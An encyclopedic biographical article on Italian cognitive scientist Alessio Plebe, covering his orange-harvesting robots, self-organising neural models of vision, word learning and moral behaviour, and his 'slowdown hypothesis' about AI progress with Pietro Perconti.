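# Alessio Plebe, philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of Messina

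## From agricultural robots to a chair in philosophy of science, 1981–2021

Alessio Plebe (born 1956) is an Italian cognitive scientist and philosopher of science who joined the University of Messina, in Sicily, in 2002 and later became a full professor there. He is best known for neural network models of how people come to recognise objects, learn words and judge actions to be wrong, and for his writings with the philosopher Pietro Perconti on whether artificial intelligence will accelerate beyond human control or understanding. He came to philosophy from engineering. Through the 1980s and 1990s he worked in Catania, also in Sicily, on machine vision and agricultural robots, the best documented of which handled oranges. He used artificial neural networks in that work and later used them to model the brain.

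### Artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Each unit receives numbers, multiplies each by the weight, or strength, of the connection it arrives on, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. In the most common form of training, a programmer shows the network examples with known answers, and after each mistake a learning procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the mistake smaller, so nobody has to set them by hand.

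In an example with invented numbers, a single unit classifies a dot in a photograph as part of an orange or part of the background. It multiplies the amounts of red, green and blue in the dot by weights of 2, −1 and −1, adds the results, and classifies the dot as fruit if the total exceeds 0.5. A sunlit orange (0.9 red, 0.5 green, 0.1 blue) gives 1.2 and a leaf (0.2, 0.6, 0.1) gives −0.3, so the unit classifies both correctly. But an orange in shade (0.4, 0.25, 0.1) gives 0.45, and the unit misses it. Training might then raise the weight on red to 2.2, which would bring the shaded orange to 0.53, enough to count as fruit, and leave the leaf below the threshold at −0.26.

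Practical networks have many such units, usually in layers, with the output of one layer feeding the next. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, has been the basis of most AI since about 2012. Plebe's orchard work came earlier, when engineers typically gave a small network one narrow job inside a larger conventional program.

### Catania and the European projects

According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Plebe, 2021), Plebe earned a degree in electronic engineering from the University of Rome in 1981. From 1982 to 1989 he was a researcher in the image processing group of AID (Agriculture Industrial Development), a company in Catania. He was a senior researcher in robotics and artificial intelligence from 1990 to 2000 at CRAM, a consortium for agricultural research in southern Italy.

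During his CRAM years, he worked on three projects in ESPRIT, the European Community's research programme in information technology, and on an Italian project to develop a citrus-picking robot (1991–1994). GALATEA (1992–1994, by his dates) was the most general of the ESPRIT projects. According to Treleaven's *Neural Computing and the GALATEA Project*, it aimed to build a complete neural computing system on top of the programming environment for neural networks developed in an earlier project, PYGMALION. CORDIS, the European research database, lists a dedicated chip for small networks and two industrial vision applications connected to live cameras among the plans for GALATEA's last phase. The second project, CONNY (1993–1995), applied neural networks to robot control. The third, PREFER (1995–1997), dealt with evaluating fruit in real time, and ESPRIT chose it as one of its success stories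 in 1997.

Grading was an attractive problem because the oranges are brought to the camera. It was also the only step in citrus packing houses that machines did not yet perform, according to *High speed vision-based quality grading of oranges* (Recce, Taylor and colleagues, 1996), which Plebe co-wrote. Their system sorted oranges between 55 and 100 mm across into three quality bands by the look of the skin. It took images of each orange from six directions as it flew through an inspection chamber. A camera can easily mistake the calyx, the point where the stem joins the fruit, for a blemish, so a neural network identified the calyx from the way colour changes outward from its centre. The network used a mathematical description of the image that stays the same however the orange is turned. Packing houses needed five to ten oranges a second, and the program met that pace partly by spending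 less time on clean fruit than on doubtful fruit.

### Finding and picking an orange

On the tree, leaves hide the fruit, the sun changes its apparent colour, and the robot has to work out how far away the fruit is. *Vision and neural control for an orange harvesting robot* (Recce, Taylor and colleagues, 1996), which Plebe again co-wrote, describes a tracked vehicle with a big hydraulic arm. The arm ended in a platform with two independent telescopic arms, each with a camera inside its gripper. An undated web page, *OPR Orange Picking Robot*, describes a version at the CRAM laboratories that moved on a trolley, and gives the best account of the picking. A small tray slid out beneath the orange before the clippers cut the stalk, and the tray and the lower jaw together kept the fruit from dropping.

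The vision system used colour first, then shape. Kapach, Barnea and colleagues (2012) explain both stages in their review of the field, *Computer vision for fruit harvesting robots*. Plebe and his colleague Giorgio Grasso trained a neural network on examples of fruit and background, then used it to build a look-up table that classified every possible colour as one or the other. The table saved time because the program could look up each pixel's class without running the network again.

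Colour alone could not separate overlapping oranges, which appear as a single orange-coloured blob. The second stage followed the outline of each blob and treated every short stretch of it as an arc of a circle. The program calculated the radius by dividing the arc's length by the angle it turned through, in radians, then used the radius and the arc's position to estimate the circle's centre. The estimated centre hardly moved while the program followed the edge of one orange, but jumped when the outline passed to the next. The program then averaged the centres and radii collected up to that point, recorded one fruit, and started on the next.

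The system measured depth using pairs of cameras. An orange appears in a slightly different place in each camera's image, and the difference is larger when the fruit is nearer. Kapach and colleagues note that the system had more than one pair, mainly to capture more of the fruit and to cope with extreme lighting.

Moving the arm to the fruit was a separate problem. A telescopic arm responds differently to commands when it is extended than when it is drawn in, so a controller with one fixed description of the arm will sometimes be wrong. In *Manipulator adaptive control by neural networks in an orange picking robot*, Cavalieri and Plebe (1996) used a neural network for process identification, which means learning from data how a machine responds to commands. The network supplied an up-to-date description of the arm to the robot's existing control system, which continued to steer it. Cavalieri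 and Plebe reported that the combination performed better, and argued that it would carry over to any machine with similar dynamics.

By 2001 the vision system was part of the first complete full-scale prototype, which Plebe and Grasso presented in *Localization of spherical fruits for robotic harvesting* (2001). In tests on 673 oranges, it located 87% of the ripe fruit and reported about 15 false oranges for every 100 real ones. The robot's weak point was light. Over 721 oranges, its picking success was 85% under a cloudy sky but only 52% with the sun low. Each orange took between 5.5 and 9.7 seconds. It is uncertain whether the picking percentages count every ripe orange on the tree or only those the cameras had found, and whether the times include moving the platform. Even so, the robot was fast for its day, as harvesting robots for all crops averaged 33 seconds a fruit between 1982 and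 2012.

The problem was still unsolved years after Plebe left it. In *A prototype of an orange picking robot* (2005), Muscato, Prestifilippo and colleagues reported that a later machine took 8.7 seconds per orange, against a reference time of 6 seconds, and acknowledged that it could not yet replace human pickers. Seven years later, Kapach and colleagues wrote that three decades of research had not brought any selective harvesting robot to commercial maturity. They considered good vision necessary for success, though they did not attribute the failure to vision alone.

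### Sharing the fruit between two arms

*A Neural-Network-Based Approach to the Double Traveling Salesman Problem* (Plebe and Anile, 2002) addresses the order in which a harvesting robot with two arms should pick fruit. With one arm, this is a form of the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest route that visits every place on a list and returns to the start. With two arms, it becomes the double travelling salesman problem, in which the program must also assign each orange to an arm and keep the arms from hitting each other.

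In a small example with invented positions, four oranges, A, B, C and D, hang in a row at height 3, at horizontal positions 0, 4, 6 and 10. The left arm starts and ends at ground level at position 0, and the right arm does the same at position 10.

| Left arm takes | Right arm takes | Left route | Right route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | C, D | 12.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| A, C | B, D | 15.7 | 15.7 | 31.4 |
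| A, B, C | D | 15.7 | 6.0 | 21.7 |

The second plan is bad because both routes are longer and both arms sweep the stretch between B and C, where they can collide. The third involves the least movement overall but takes longer than the first, because the right arm finishes early and waits. To finish fastest, the planner should make the longer of the two routes as short as possible. Faigl (2016) later pursued this "minmax" goal for teams of robots in *An Application of Self-Organizing Map for Multirobot Multigoal Path Planning*. A computer can try all 120 ordered plans for four oranges, but with twenty there are about 51 billion billion.

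Plebe and the mathematician Marcello Anile used a self-organising map, a kind of neural network whose units adjust to the input without being given the right answers. In a route planner, each unit has a position in space, and lines join the units into routes. Suppose, in the same invented orchard, that the left arm's route has units at (1, 2) and (3, 2), and the right arm's at (7, 2) and (9, 2). The program presents orange B, at (4, 3). The nearest unit, at (3, 2), moves halfway to the orange, to (3.5, 2.5), and its neighbour on the same route moves a tenth of the way, to (1.3, 2.1). When the program then presents orange A, at (0, 3), the neighbour is nearest and moves halfway towards it. After many rounds with ever smaller steps, each unit settles on an orange, and the order of the units along each route is the picking order for that arm.

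Plebe and Anile began with as many units as there were fruit and added two things to the general scheme. The first was a mechanism for deleting and creating units as the process ran, which helps when one unit keeps winning several fruit and another wins none. The second changed how the units competed. If only distance counted, a unit on the left arm's route that lay near orange C could win it and pull the left route across the right one. The program therefore also took account of the path joining the units, which kept the routes from tangling and the arms from colliding.

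They found the method efficient and reliable in tests, and a simplified version for a single salesman led them to think the additions had uses beyond the orchard. Plebe acknowledged that neural networks at the time did not match the best conventional methods on the ordinary travelling salesman problem, but he claimed that a self-organising map could do well if the right mechanisms supplemented it. For the robot, it also had the advantage of handling routes and collisions in one process.

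### From computing to philosophy

After CRAM, Plebe held a research fellowship in mathematics and computer science at the University of Catania in 2001–2002. During this time he also worked with Anile on neural networks for simulating electronic circuits. In 2002 he moved to Messina's department of cognitive science as a researcher. While there, in his late forties, he completed a doctorate in philosophy of language at the University of Palermo, which his CV dates to 2003 and the publisher's biography on the bookseller Abbey's website dates to 2004.

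His formal discipline took longer to change. Italian universities assign each academic post to an official sector, and Plebe's first post at Messina was in the one the university calls information-processing systems. He was an associate professor in computer science from 2005, and transferred at the same rank to logic and philosophy of science in 2015.

His research had changed subject well before that. In *Alessio Plebe*, a publication list from an online database of computer science authors, the entries up to 2002 concern orange grading, fruit localisation, circuits and routes. Agriculture does not appear after that. From 2005 the titles are about how visual recognition develops, and later about first words and moral behaviour. So for roughly ten years he held posts in computing while building models of the mind and brain. SEME (2002–2004), one of his first projects at Messina, was to produce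 a multilingual visual dictionary of ethnographic heritage, so it already combined pictures and words, which his models would later try to connect. He also kept up some engineering work, and lists two projects on safety in high-risk industry between 2008 and 2012.

Plebe gained his last promotion through a procedure that lets Italian universities promote staff they already employ. In September 2020 a rector's decree of the University of Messina (2020) approved the selection committee's work and declared him eligible for a full professorship in logic and philosophy of science. His CV dates the post from 2021, and no later dated source confirms it. He was still publishing in 2025, with a paper on the network design used in most chatbots. In October 2026 he turned seventy, the age at which Italian professors usually retire.

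## Neural models of vision, word meaning and moral behaviour, 2004–2021

In Plebe's orchard route planner, a program picked the unit nearest to an orange and moved it towards the fruit. His models of the brain also organise themselves, but in most of them the units compete through the connections between them, as seems to happen in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. From the mid-2000s he linked several of these self-organising maps together and exposed them to photographs, speech and, later, a scenario involving a stolen apple. He wanted to find out how much of a mature brain area's work could come from experience and a simple learning rule, without an inborn design.

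### How a self-organising cortical map works

Plebe built his models from LISSOM maps, a design Joseph Sirosh and Risto Miikkulainen published in 1997. Each map is a flat grid of units that represents a patch of cortex. A unit receives signals from a small circle of the layer below, which for the first map is a small part of the image on the eye. It also receives signals from other units on the same map; typically, nearby units excite it and more distant ones inhibit it. In the word-learning models' version of V1, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, excitation reaches 1.5 units and inhibition reaches 7. An image sets off activity across the map, the short connections gather it into patches, and the longer ones suppress the weaker patches. The activity settles after about ten steps.

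In *Learning Visual Invariance* (2006), Plebe gave the simplest form of the equation for the activity of unit $i$ at step $k$:

$$x_i^{(k)} = f\left(\gamma_A\,\vec a_i\cdot\vec v_i + \gamma_E\,\vec e_i\cdot\vec x_{E,i}^{\,(k-1)} - \gamma_H\,\vec h_i\cdot\vec x_{H,i}^{\,(k-1)}\right)$$

Here $\vec v_i$ lists the signals arriving from below, and $\vec a_i$ lists the weights of the connections that carry them. The lists $\vec x_{E,i}$ and $\vec x_{H,i}$ hold the previous step's activity of the units that excite and inhibit unit $i$, and $\vec e_i$ and $\vec h_i$ hold the weights of those connections. A dot between two lists means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The constants $\gamma_A$, $\gamma_E$ and $\gamma_H$ set how much each source counts, and the function $f$ keeps the result between 0 and 1.

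Once the activity has settled, the program adjusts the weights from below:

$$\Delta\vec a_i = \frac{\vec a_i+\eta\,x_i\,\vec v_i}{\lVert\vec a_i+\eta\,x_i\,\vec v_i\rVert}-\vec a_i$$

$\Delta\vec a_i$ is the change in the weights, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $x_i$ is the settled activity. The double bars mean the sum of the entries' absolute values, as Plebe specified in *A Neural Model of Moral Decisions* (2014). The term $\eta\,x_i\,\vec v_i$ expresses Hebb's rule, by which a connection grows when the units at both ends are active together. The division keeps the sum of the unit's weights at 1, so one connection can grow only if others shrink. Rules of the same form adjust the excitatory and inhibitory connections.

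In an example with invented numbers, a unit has three connections from below, with weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and only the first carries a signal, of 1. With all three constants set to 1, the unit receives 0.4 from below. If its neighbours add 0.3 in excitation and subtract 0.2 in inhibition, its activity is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, Hebb's rule adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 to the first weight, making the three weights 0.65, 0.4 and 0.2. Dividing each by their total, 1.25, gives 0.52, 0.32 and 0.16. The first weight has risen from 0.4 to 0.52, so the unit will respond more strongly to the same signal. Its near neighbours tend to be active at the same time and their weights shift the same way, so units close together end up with similar preferences.

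### From edges to whole objects

Before showing the maps any photographs, Plebe trained them on artificial blobs that imitated the spontaneous activity of the retina before birth. In *Self-Organization of Object Categories in a Cortical Artificial Model*, he reported that elongated blobs made the units of the V1 map respond to edges. Each unit responded most strongly to one orientation, and that orientation changed gradually across the map, as it does in real V1.

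Two papers, from 2007 and 2012, focused on the next area, V2. The V2 map was trained on images of paired elongated blobs that met at one end, and its units came to respond to angles, especially those between 60 and 150 degrees. Neuroscientists had recently found angle-sensitive cells in the V2 of monkeys. The model's result is less striking because the training images were themselves corners, but it shows that the rule that produced edge detectors in one map could produce angle detectors in the next. How real V2 cells build their preferences is still unsettled. In *A Two-Layer Model Explains Higher-Order Feature Selectivity of V2 Neurons*, a later study of macaques, Oleskiw, Lieber and colleagues describe a functional account for complex natural features as elusive.

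Plebe and Rosaria Grazia Domenella extended the chain to whole objects. *Object recognition by artificial cortical maps* (2007) is based on two assumptions. The first is that the brain recognises an object from its flat image on the retina, without reconstructing the object's geometry. The second is that the processing steps develop through experience and the basic mechanisms of plasticity, the capacity of neural connections to change, rather than being fixed in advance by genes.

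Plebe had tested a similar model the year before, in *Learning Visual Invariance*, on 100 everyday objects, each photographed 72 times on a turntable in 5-degree steps. He first measured how much a change of viewpoint altered the activity in the top map. Two photographs of the same object taken 30 degrees apart had an average correlation of 0.78, while the activity patterns they produced had an average correlation of 0.94. At 60 degrees the figures were 0.65 and 0.85. These figures could be misleading on their own, because a map that responded in much the same way to everything would also score well.

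The second test was whether the patterns identified the object. An ordinary self-organising map sorted the patterns, and Plebe labelled each of the map's units with the object that activated it most often. After training on three views of each object, the system identified 82% of all the photographs, and training on all 72 views did not improve the result. It recognised 37 of the 100 objects from every angle. The scoring was lenient because his formulas use the same photographs to assign the labels and to measure accuracy.

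### First words and adjectives

To model word learning, Plebe added a pathway for sound, working with Vivian De la Cruz at Messina and Marco Mazzone at Catania. They gave the first full account in *Simulating the acquisition of object names* (2007). They trained the sound maps on the 7,200 most common English words of three to ten letters, spoken by a speech synthesiser. They then sorted the 100 objects by hand into 38 categories and presented each photograph with the spoken name of its category. A map at the top received the output of both pathways.

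Names helped the model tell individual objects apart. It identified the two objects in the category "tool" 37.5% of the time from the photograph alone and 72.2% of the time from the photograph and name together. For the telephone, accuracy rose from 30.6% to 100%. Plebe and colleagues compared the improvement for tools to the psychologist Linda Smith's proposal that words help children form categories. But a name also narrows the choice by itself, and because the collection contained only one telephone, the word "telephone" was enough to identify it. The difference between shapes is more informative, since names helped most with awkward shapes and barely improved accuracy for cylinders, from 90.7% to 92.6%.

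None of their four tests measured whether the model could identify the right category from a photograph alone, as a child does when naming a cup. Given only the spoken word, the model identified the right category for 37 of the 38 names but failed every time on "cup".

Plebe later made the task harder by using a male and a female voice, each at two speeds. He also compared two versions of the top map, one built with LISSOM and the other an ordinary self-organising map, in which the closest unit simply wins. Plebe reported these average accuracies for categories, when the model received both the object and its name:

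| Top map | Both voices | Male only | Female only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISSOM | 69.0% | 85.3% | 90.2% |
| Ordinary map | 95.0% | 99.9% | 98.7% |

LISSOM, the version closer to the brain, did worse than the ordinary map. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because Plebe read the two maps in different ways. For the ordinary map, he looked up the label of the winning unit. For LISSOM, he used a population code, in which a group of units together represents a category. For each category, such as cups, he found the units that responded more to it than to any other, and he then classified each new input by whichever group was most active.

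In *First Words Learning* (2010), Plebe, Mazzone and De la Cruz studied fast mapping, children's ability to pick up a new word after very few encounters. They found signs of it as their model gradually learned more objects and labels, without catastrophic loss of earlier learning. They concluded that perception and self-organisation may be enough to explain the earliest words, without a specialised word-learning mechanism. Later work supports the idea that prior learning matters. In *Brain-constrained neural modeling explains fast mapping of words to meaning* (2023), Constant, Pulvermüller and Tomasello found that networks already familiar with the sounds and concepts formed word-specific representations after 1 to 10 learning events, while networks without that background took 40 to 100.

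Adjectives are harder for children to learn than nouns, and are almost absent from their first vocabularies. Children struggle so much with colour words that Darwin wondered whether they start out colour-blind. Plebe, De la Cruz and Mazzone published two models of adjective learning, in 2012 and 2013. The title of the second, *In learning nouns and adjectives remembering matters*, suggests that memory is part of the explanation.

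An obvious objection to all these models is that regularities in experience do not show which features matter. The psychologist Frank Keil and his colleagues pointed out that nearly every washing machine is white, yet everyone knows that whiteness does not make something a washing machine. Plebe replied that the brain ranks features by how well they predict the category, and revises the ranking with each new example. He suspected that many young children do think being white is important to being a washing machine. This is a reasonable answer about young children, but it does not explain how adults learn that colour is irrelevant. Plebe accepted that other mechanisms, including language, must contribute.

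### Neurosemantics and representation

Plebe had been writing about language as computation since *Il linguaggio come calcolo* ("Language as calculation", 2004), whose subtitle describes a path from Boole's logic to neural networks. A second Italian book, *Neuroni immateriali* ("Immaterial neurons"), followed in 2009.

The fullest statement of the programme is *Neurosemantics* (2016), written with De la Cruz. The title word can refer to the meaning of neural activity or to how neural activity explains the meaning of language. The book is mainly about the second, according to its abstracts on the philosophy database PhilPeople. Traditional semantics looks for precise mathematical models of the relation between words and the world. Plebe and De la Cruz also sought such models, but based the mathematics on neural circuits. In their account, the meaning of "cup" depends on how experience has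 organised the circuits that connect the sound of the word with the look of cups.

The approach works best for things that can be photographed. Plebe and De la Cruz admitted that their own models left out much of the complexity of real language and used the last chapter to present other researchers' models that fill some of these gaps.

It also presupposes that patterns of neural activity represent things, which some philosophers dispute. In *Neural Representations Beyond "Plus X"* (2018), Plebe and De la Cruz defended structural representation, the view that a representation shares a structure with what it represents. The usual way to make this precise is homomorphism, a mapping that preserves relations. Numbers on a scale represent weights in this sense, because a heavier object always gets a larger number. But this condition is too easy to meet, since a row of books arranged by height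 has the same order as a family arranged by age without representing the family.

Other defenders therefore require homomorphism "plus X", where X is a further condition, such as that the creature makes use of the match. Plebe and De la Cruz thought the problem was instead that "the mind" is vaguer than the world it is supposed to represent. Measurement avoids this problem because it maps things to numbers, which mathematicians understand very well. They proposed replacing "the mind" with population codes, and argued that several of the proposed Xs would then follow naturally. This is only a sketch of a theory, but researchers can measure population codes.

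### Learning not to steal

By the time *Neurosemantics* appeared, Plebe had also built what he believed was the first neural model of moral behaviour. He described a version in 2014 and named it MONE, for Moral Neural Engine, in *Neurocomputational model of moral behaviour* (2015). The model follows a tradition going back to David Hume, in which emotion is essential to moral judgement.

In Plebe's 2014 description, the model has two main circuits. In the first, the orbitofrontal cortex combines sight and taste, and a loop through the ventral striatum, a reward centre, attaches a positive value to food. In the second, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex weighs that value against a negative one from the amygdala, which in the model responds to angry faces. All of these areas are represented by small maps, and the one for the ventromedial prefrontal cortex has 144 units.

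In the first stage of training, the model received pictures of an apple or a plus sign, along with their taste. It took the apple 60% of the time after 5,000 rounds and 90% by the end, while the figure for the plus sign fell below 5%. In the second stage, apples in the bottom right of the scene belonged to someone else, and a sad, angry face appeared after them. By the end, the model took fewer than 1% of these apples but still more than 90% of the others.

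Plebe claimed that the model had learned a moral rule, in the sense of an imperative inhibition against certain actions. This overstates what the model learned, which was only to tell forbidden apples from free ones. To obtain its decisions, Plebe used population codes to work out whether its prefrontal activity best matched a free apple, a forbidden apple or a plus sign. He had already specified that the first meant "take" and the other two meant "leave".

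Even a real inhibition would fall short of moral judgement. Someone who thinks stealing is wrong can condemn a theft by a stranger, or one that nobody notices, and the model can do neither. Its rule would be hard to distinguish from a habit of avoiding angry people. According to Cushman (2015), a psychologist at Harvard, moral decisions seem to use much the same machinery as ordinary choices about value, yet morality often feels like an absolute constraint. MONE fits the idea of shared machinery but does not explain why morality feels absolute. Plebe expected its contribution to moral science to be modest. He noted that it covers only one kind of wrongdoing and leaves out relevant brain areas, including the cingulate cortex and the hippocampus.

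The 2016 paper *What is 'wrong' in a neural model* seems, from the quotation marks in its title, to be about the moral word "wrong" rather than a model's faults. *Neurosemantics* also has a chapter on the meaning of moral terms.

Plebe next studied the moral decisions of human drivers. *Moral dilemmas in self-driving cars* (2020), written with Chiara Lucifora, Giorgio Grasso and Pietro Perconti, is about accidents in which somebody is bound to get hurt. The four set out to compare what people do in an emergency in a realistic driving simulator with what they choose when they have time to think about the same situation. They continued with *Moral reasoning and automatic risk reaction during driving* (2021). The comparison matters because engineers have to decide in advance what a self-driving car will do. If drivers' reflexes differ from their considered choices, a car that copies human drivers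 would not act as people think it should.

### Is there one circuit for the whole cortex?

The cortex supports functions as different as vision, language and planning, yet it looks similar throughout. Most of it has six layers, and one well-known count found about 110 neurons in a column of tissue 30 micrometres across in almost every area examined. The main exception was the primary visual cortex, with about 270. Many neuroscientists have therefore searched for a "canonical" circuit, a basic design that the cortex repeats everywhere and that could support all its functions.

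Plebe reviewed forty years of this search in *The search of “canonical” explanations for the cerebral cortex* (2018) and concluded that every proposal had failed to reconcile the cortex's uniform structure with the variety of its functions. The proposals described the adult circuit but not how it develops, although the cortex has an enormous capacity to shape its functions around its input. David Marr, who made the first attempt in 1970, got the circuits wrong but put development at the centre. In *The atoms of neural computation* (2014), Marcus, Marblestone and Dean had already found no consensus that a canonical circuit exists. Others still find the idea useful, and *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (Granier, Wilmes and colleagues, 2025) starts from connections that recur across cortical areas and mammalian species.

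Plebe's own maps illustrate the kind of explanation he wanted, because they develop and acquire different functions with the same equations. They also show how difficult such an explanation is to achieve. Plebe and colleagues acknowledged that the differences between their maps came partly from "different structural parameters", which they had set themselves. For example, they weighted the input from below at 1.5 in V1 and 50 in V2, and in V2 they reversed the usual pattern, so that excitation reached farther than inhibition.

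In the 2018 paper Plebe also discussed a test that the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed for models of the brain. Under this test, a model explains something only to the extent that its parts correspond to parts of the real mechanism, and its equations to the causal relations between them. His V1 map does fairly well, but the ordinary map that scored 95% on categories does badly because it doesn't correspond to any particular area of the brain.

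## The slowdown hypothesis and its revision, 2010–2022

Plebe developed his main argument about the future of AI with Pietro Perconti, a philosopher of language and mind who had joined the same department at Messina in 2001, a year before him. They thought machines might one day match human intelligence, but doubted that this would set off a runaway rise in machine intelligence, because each success in imitating the mind reveals more to imitate. Their first example was V1, the starting point of Plebe's models of vision. They later had to revise the argument because of deep learning, and by 2022 they were more concerned about intelligence that belongs to nobody.

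### A Turing test for experience

The earliest joint paper in Perconti's curriculum vitae is *Qualia Turing Test: Designing a Test for the Phenomenal Mind* (2010). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the sting of a burn. The paper was part of a symposium in Leicester that marked sixty years since Alan Turing proposed his test for machine intelligence. The call for papers, *Towards a Comprehensive Intelligence Test (TCIT)* (2009), describes the standard version of the test, in which a judge converses blindly with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart after five minutes.

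A test for qualia is harder to design, because a machine might answer every question about red without experiencing anything. Müller and Ayesh (2012), in *Revisiting Turing and His Test*, explained why researchers still wanted one. Turing's method turns a hidden process into observable behaviour, so in principle a judge can apply the same standard to machines and people. Plebe and Perconti supported the 2012 Birmingham symposium that produced this volume.

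### Three successes and what followed

The singularity hypothesis goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better at designing machines. It would design a still better machine, which would do the same in turn.

In *The slowdown hypothesis*, an extended abstract, Plebe and Perconti (2011) accepted that human-like machines were possible. They found none of the philosophical objections compelling, including John Searle's argument that a program can manipulate symbols without understanding them. But they doubted that progress would accelerate afterwards, and they gave three cases from the history of neuroscience and AI.

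In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported how single cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to visual stimuli. Researchers later simulated such cells and expected this to lead to artificial vision comparable to human vision. Plebe and Perconti thought that nothing similar had come in the next forty years, and that the primary visual cortex (V1) had turned out to handle only the simplest part of vision.

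The example from language was a recurrent network that Jeffrey Elman published in 1990. It kept some memory of the sentence by feeding its previous state back in with each new word. With a vocabulary of just a few words, it learned aspects of grammar and meaning. Twenty years later, in their view, no model had achieved comparable results, and small improvements had required much more complicated systems.

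Plebe and Perconti's last case was the equations Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 to describe how the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane changes. Plebe and Perconti called them the biggest success in the mathematical modelling of the brain and found nothing of similar importance since.

They inferred a common pattern, in which a success first looks like the start of rapid progress and then turns out to cover only a small part of the whole. They conceded that they had no "knockdown argument" that the slowdown is intrinsic to building intelligent machines, only good evidence so far.

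The evidence for a slowdown was weaker than they thought, because anyone who starts from a field's biggest success will usually find that what came next was smaller. The nerve-cell case also matters only if a machine has to copy nerve cells in detail.

### The mathematical model

The full chapter, *The Slowdown Hypothesis* (Plebe and Perconti, 2012), appeared in a collection called *Singularity Hypotheses* and adds a simple model. It treats intelligent behaviour as a set $P$ of processes. Each process $p$ has a performance $b_p$ between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best reference performance, and the distance still to cover is the sum of the gaps:

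$$D=\sum_{p\in P}(1-b_p)$$

Research shrinks the gap on each process. After $s$ years the gap is $e^{-s/a}$, so with $a=25$, one of the values they used, 37% of the gap remains after 25 years. But every few years, some processes give rise to new ones, on which research has barely begun. This can happen when one process turns out to be two, or when researchers looking for one thing in the brain find another.

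In their simulations, new processes arrived every five or eight years, and $D$ grew over the century instead of falling to 0. The assumptions guarantee this result, because $D$ eventually rises as long as the number of processes keeps multiplying, however fast researchers improve each one. In a more optimistic version, later processes counted for less and new ones became rarer, and $D$ stayed around 1.

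To show that real research follows this pattern, they drew a tree of 13 lines of work on simulating vision, including two of Plebe's own models. They admitted that their choice of branches was largely subjective. The tree also changed their argument, because in 2011 they had written that almost nothing beyond V1 had been rigorously simulated.

The main difficulty is that $D$ counts only the processes researchers already know. Plebe and Perconti acknowledged this and wrote a second equation that includes every process general intelligence requires and assigns undiscovered ones a performance of 0. They did not plot it, since nobody knows the full list, but it behaves very differently from $D$. In an example with invented numbers, intelligence requires ten processes. Every decade, researchers halve the gap on each known process, and the number of known processes doubles until they have found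 all ten.

| Year | Known processes | Gap on known processes | Gap on all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 20 | 8 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 30 | 10 | 4.75 | 4.75 |

By the measure in Plebe and Perconti's graphs, the field falls further behind for twenty years. Measured against all ten processes, it advances by 1 in the first decade, 1.5 in the second and 2.75 in the third, because researchers have more to work on. Progress can therefore accelerate even as researchers discover new problems. A real slowdown requires a further assumption, such as that new processes are harder to simulate than old ones. Plebe and Perconti mentioned one possible reason for a slowdown, the difficulty of making many processes work together, but left it out of their equations.

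They also offered a historical explanation. Early AI researchers worked with a narrow idea of intelligence as calculation, so their results built on each other. Later the idea widened to include emotional, spatial and social abilities, and knowledge spread across these areas instead of accumulating. A wider definition of intelligence doesn't make any machine less capable, though this history may well explain why AI kept disappointing people.

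### Consciousness and other people

Plebe and Perconti also made an argument that doesn't depend on the rate of progress. They thought the singularity hypothesis treats the mind as a set of individual skills that engineers can amplify beyond human level. They countered this view by citing research on how thought depends on the body, the surroundings and other people.

In the 2011 abstract, Plebe and Perconti extended this to consciousness. They argued that people predict what others will do by simulating them, much as they talk silently to themselves, and that this requires an inner space, which consciousness provides. A machine with human-like intelligence would therefore need a social kind of consciousness, and the study of consciousness keeps raising new and difficult problems.

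A reader replied online that this cannot make intelligent machines harder to build. If intelligence requires consciousness, anyone who builds an intelligent machine will have built a conscious one, and if it doesn't, the builders can ignore consciousness. But learning that a task has a hidden part is a good reason to expect it to take longer. The more doubtful step is the claim that predicting people requires an inner space, since a program might predict them from patterns in what people have said and done. The 2012 chapter dropped the comparison with inner speech and kept only the general claim that intelligence in its human form requires some kind of consciousness.

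### Yudkowsky's reply

A reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for his warnings about superintelligent machines, immediately follows the chapter in the book. He took Plebe and Perconti to be proposing diminishing returns, in which the same effort to improve a mind adds less intelligence each time. He objected that human evolution shows the opposite. Natural selection took far longer to get from the first brains to *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, than from *Australopithecus* to us, so roughly constant pressure produced growing gains.

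He also argued that AI designing AI would add a feedback loop, because the intelligence produced in one round would be used in the next. He compared this to a nuclear pile in which each neutron produces an average of 1.0006 new ones. If nothing absorbed the extra neutrons, the number of neutrons would grow about 400-fold in 10,000 generations. He thought returns would have to fall very sharply just past the human level to prevent an intelligence explosion, and he saw no sign in history that they would.

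The chapter's graphs plot the distance from a reference performance against years of research, not the intelligence gained per unit of effort, which is the curve Yudkowsky attacked. His misreading is understandable, because Plebe and Perconti also doubted that computing and design capacities could grow indefinitely even at a steady rate. But he did not answer their claim that intelligence has many parts still to discover, or their argument about the social nature of intelligence.

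Plebe and Perconti did not answer the point about feedback. In a section on machines that design machines, they asked how many artificial systems showed even early signs of designing algorithms, and answered "Not one". That was a claim about AI in 2012, whereas the singularity hypothesis is about what would happen once such a machine exists.

### What deep learning changed

The claim that vision and language had stalled was soon outdated. In 2012, the year the chapter appeared, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep neural network in a contest to identify objects in photographs. Its error rate was 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Progress in language took some years longer. The neural language models behind today's chatbots can discuss almost any subject, and they learn largely from the task Elman gave his small network, predicting the next word. His work did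 lead to further progress, but this took far more data and computing power, and a new network design.

Plebe and Perconti had noted that a new approach sometimes helps many lines of research at once, with early neural network modelling as their prime example, and that older lines may then die out. But they expected such interactions to worsen the slowdown. Deep learning had the opposite effect, as one family of methods replaced separate techniques for recognising faces, transcribing speech and translating.

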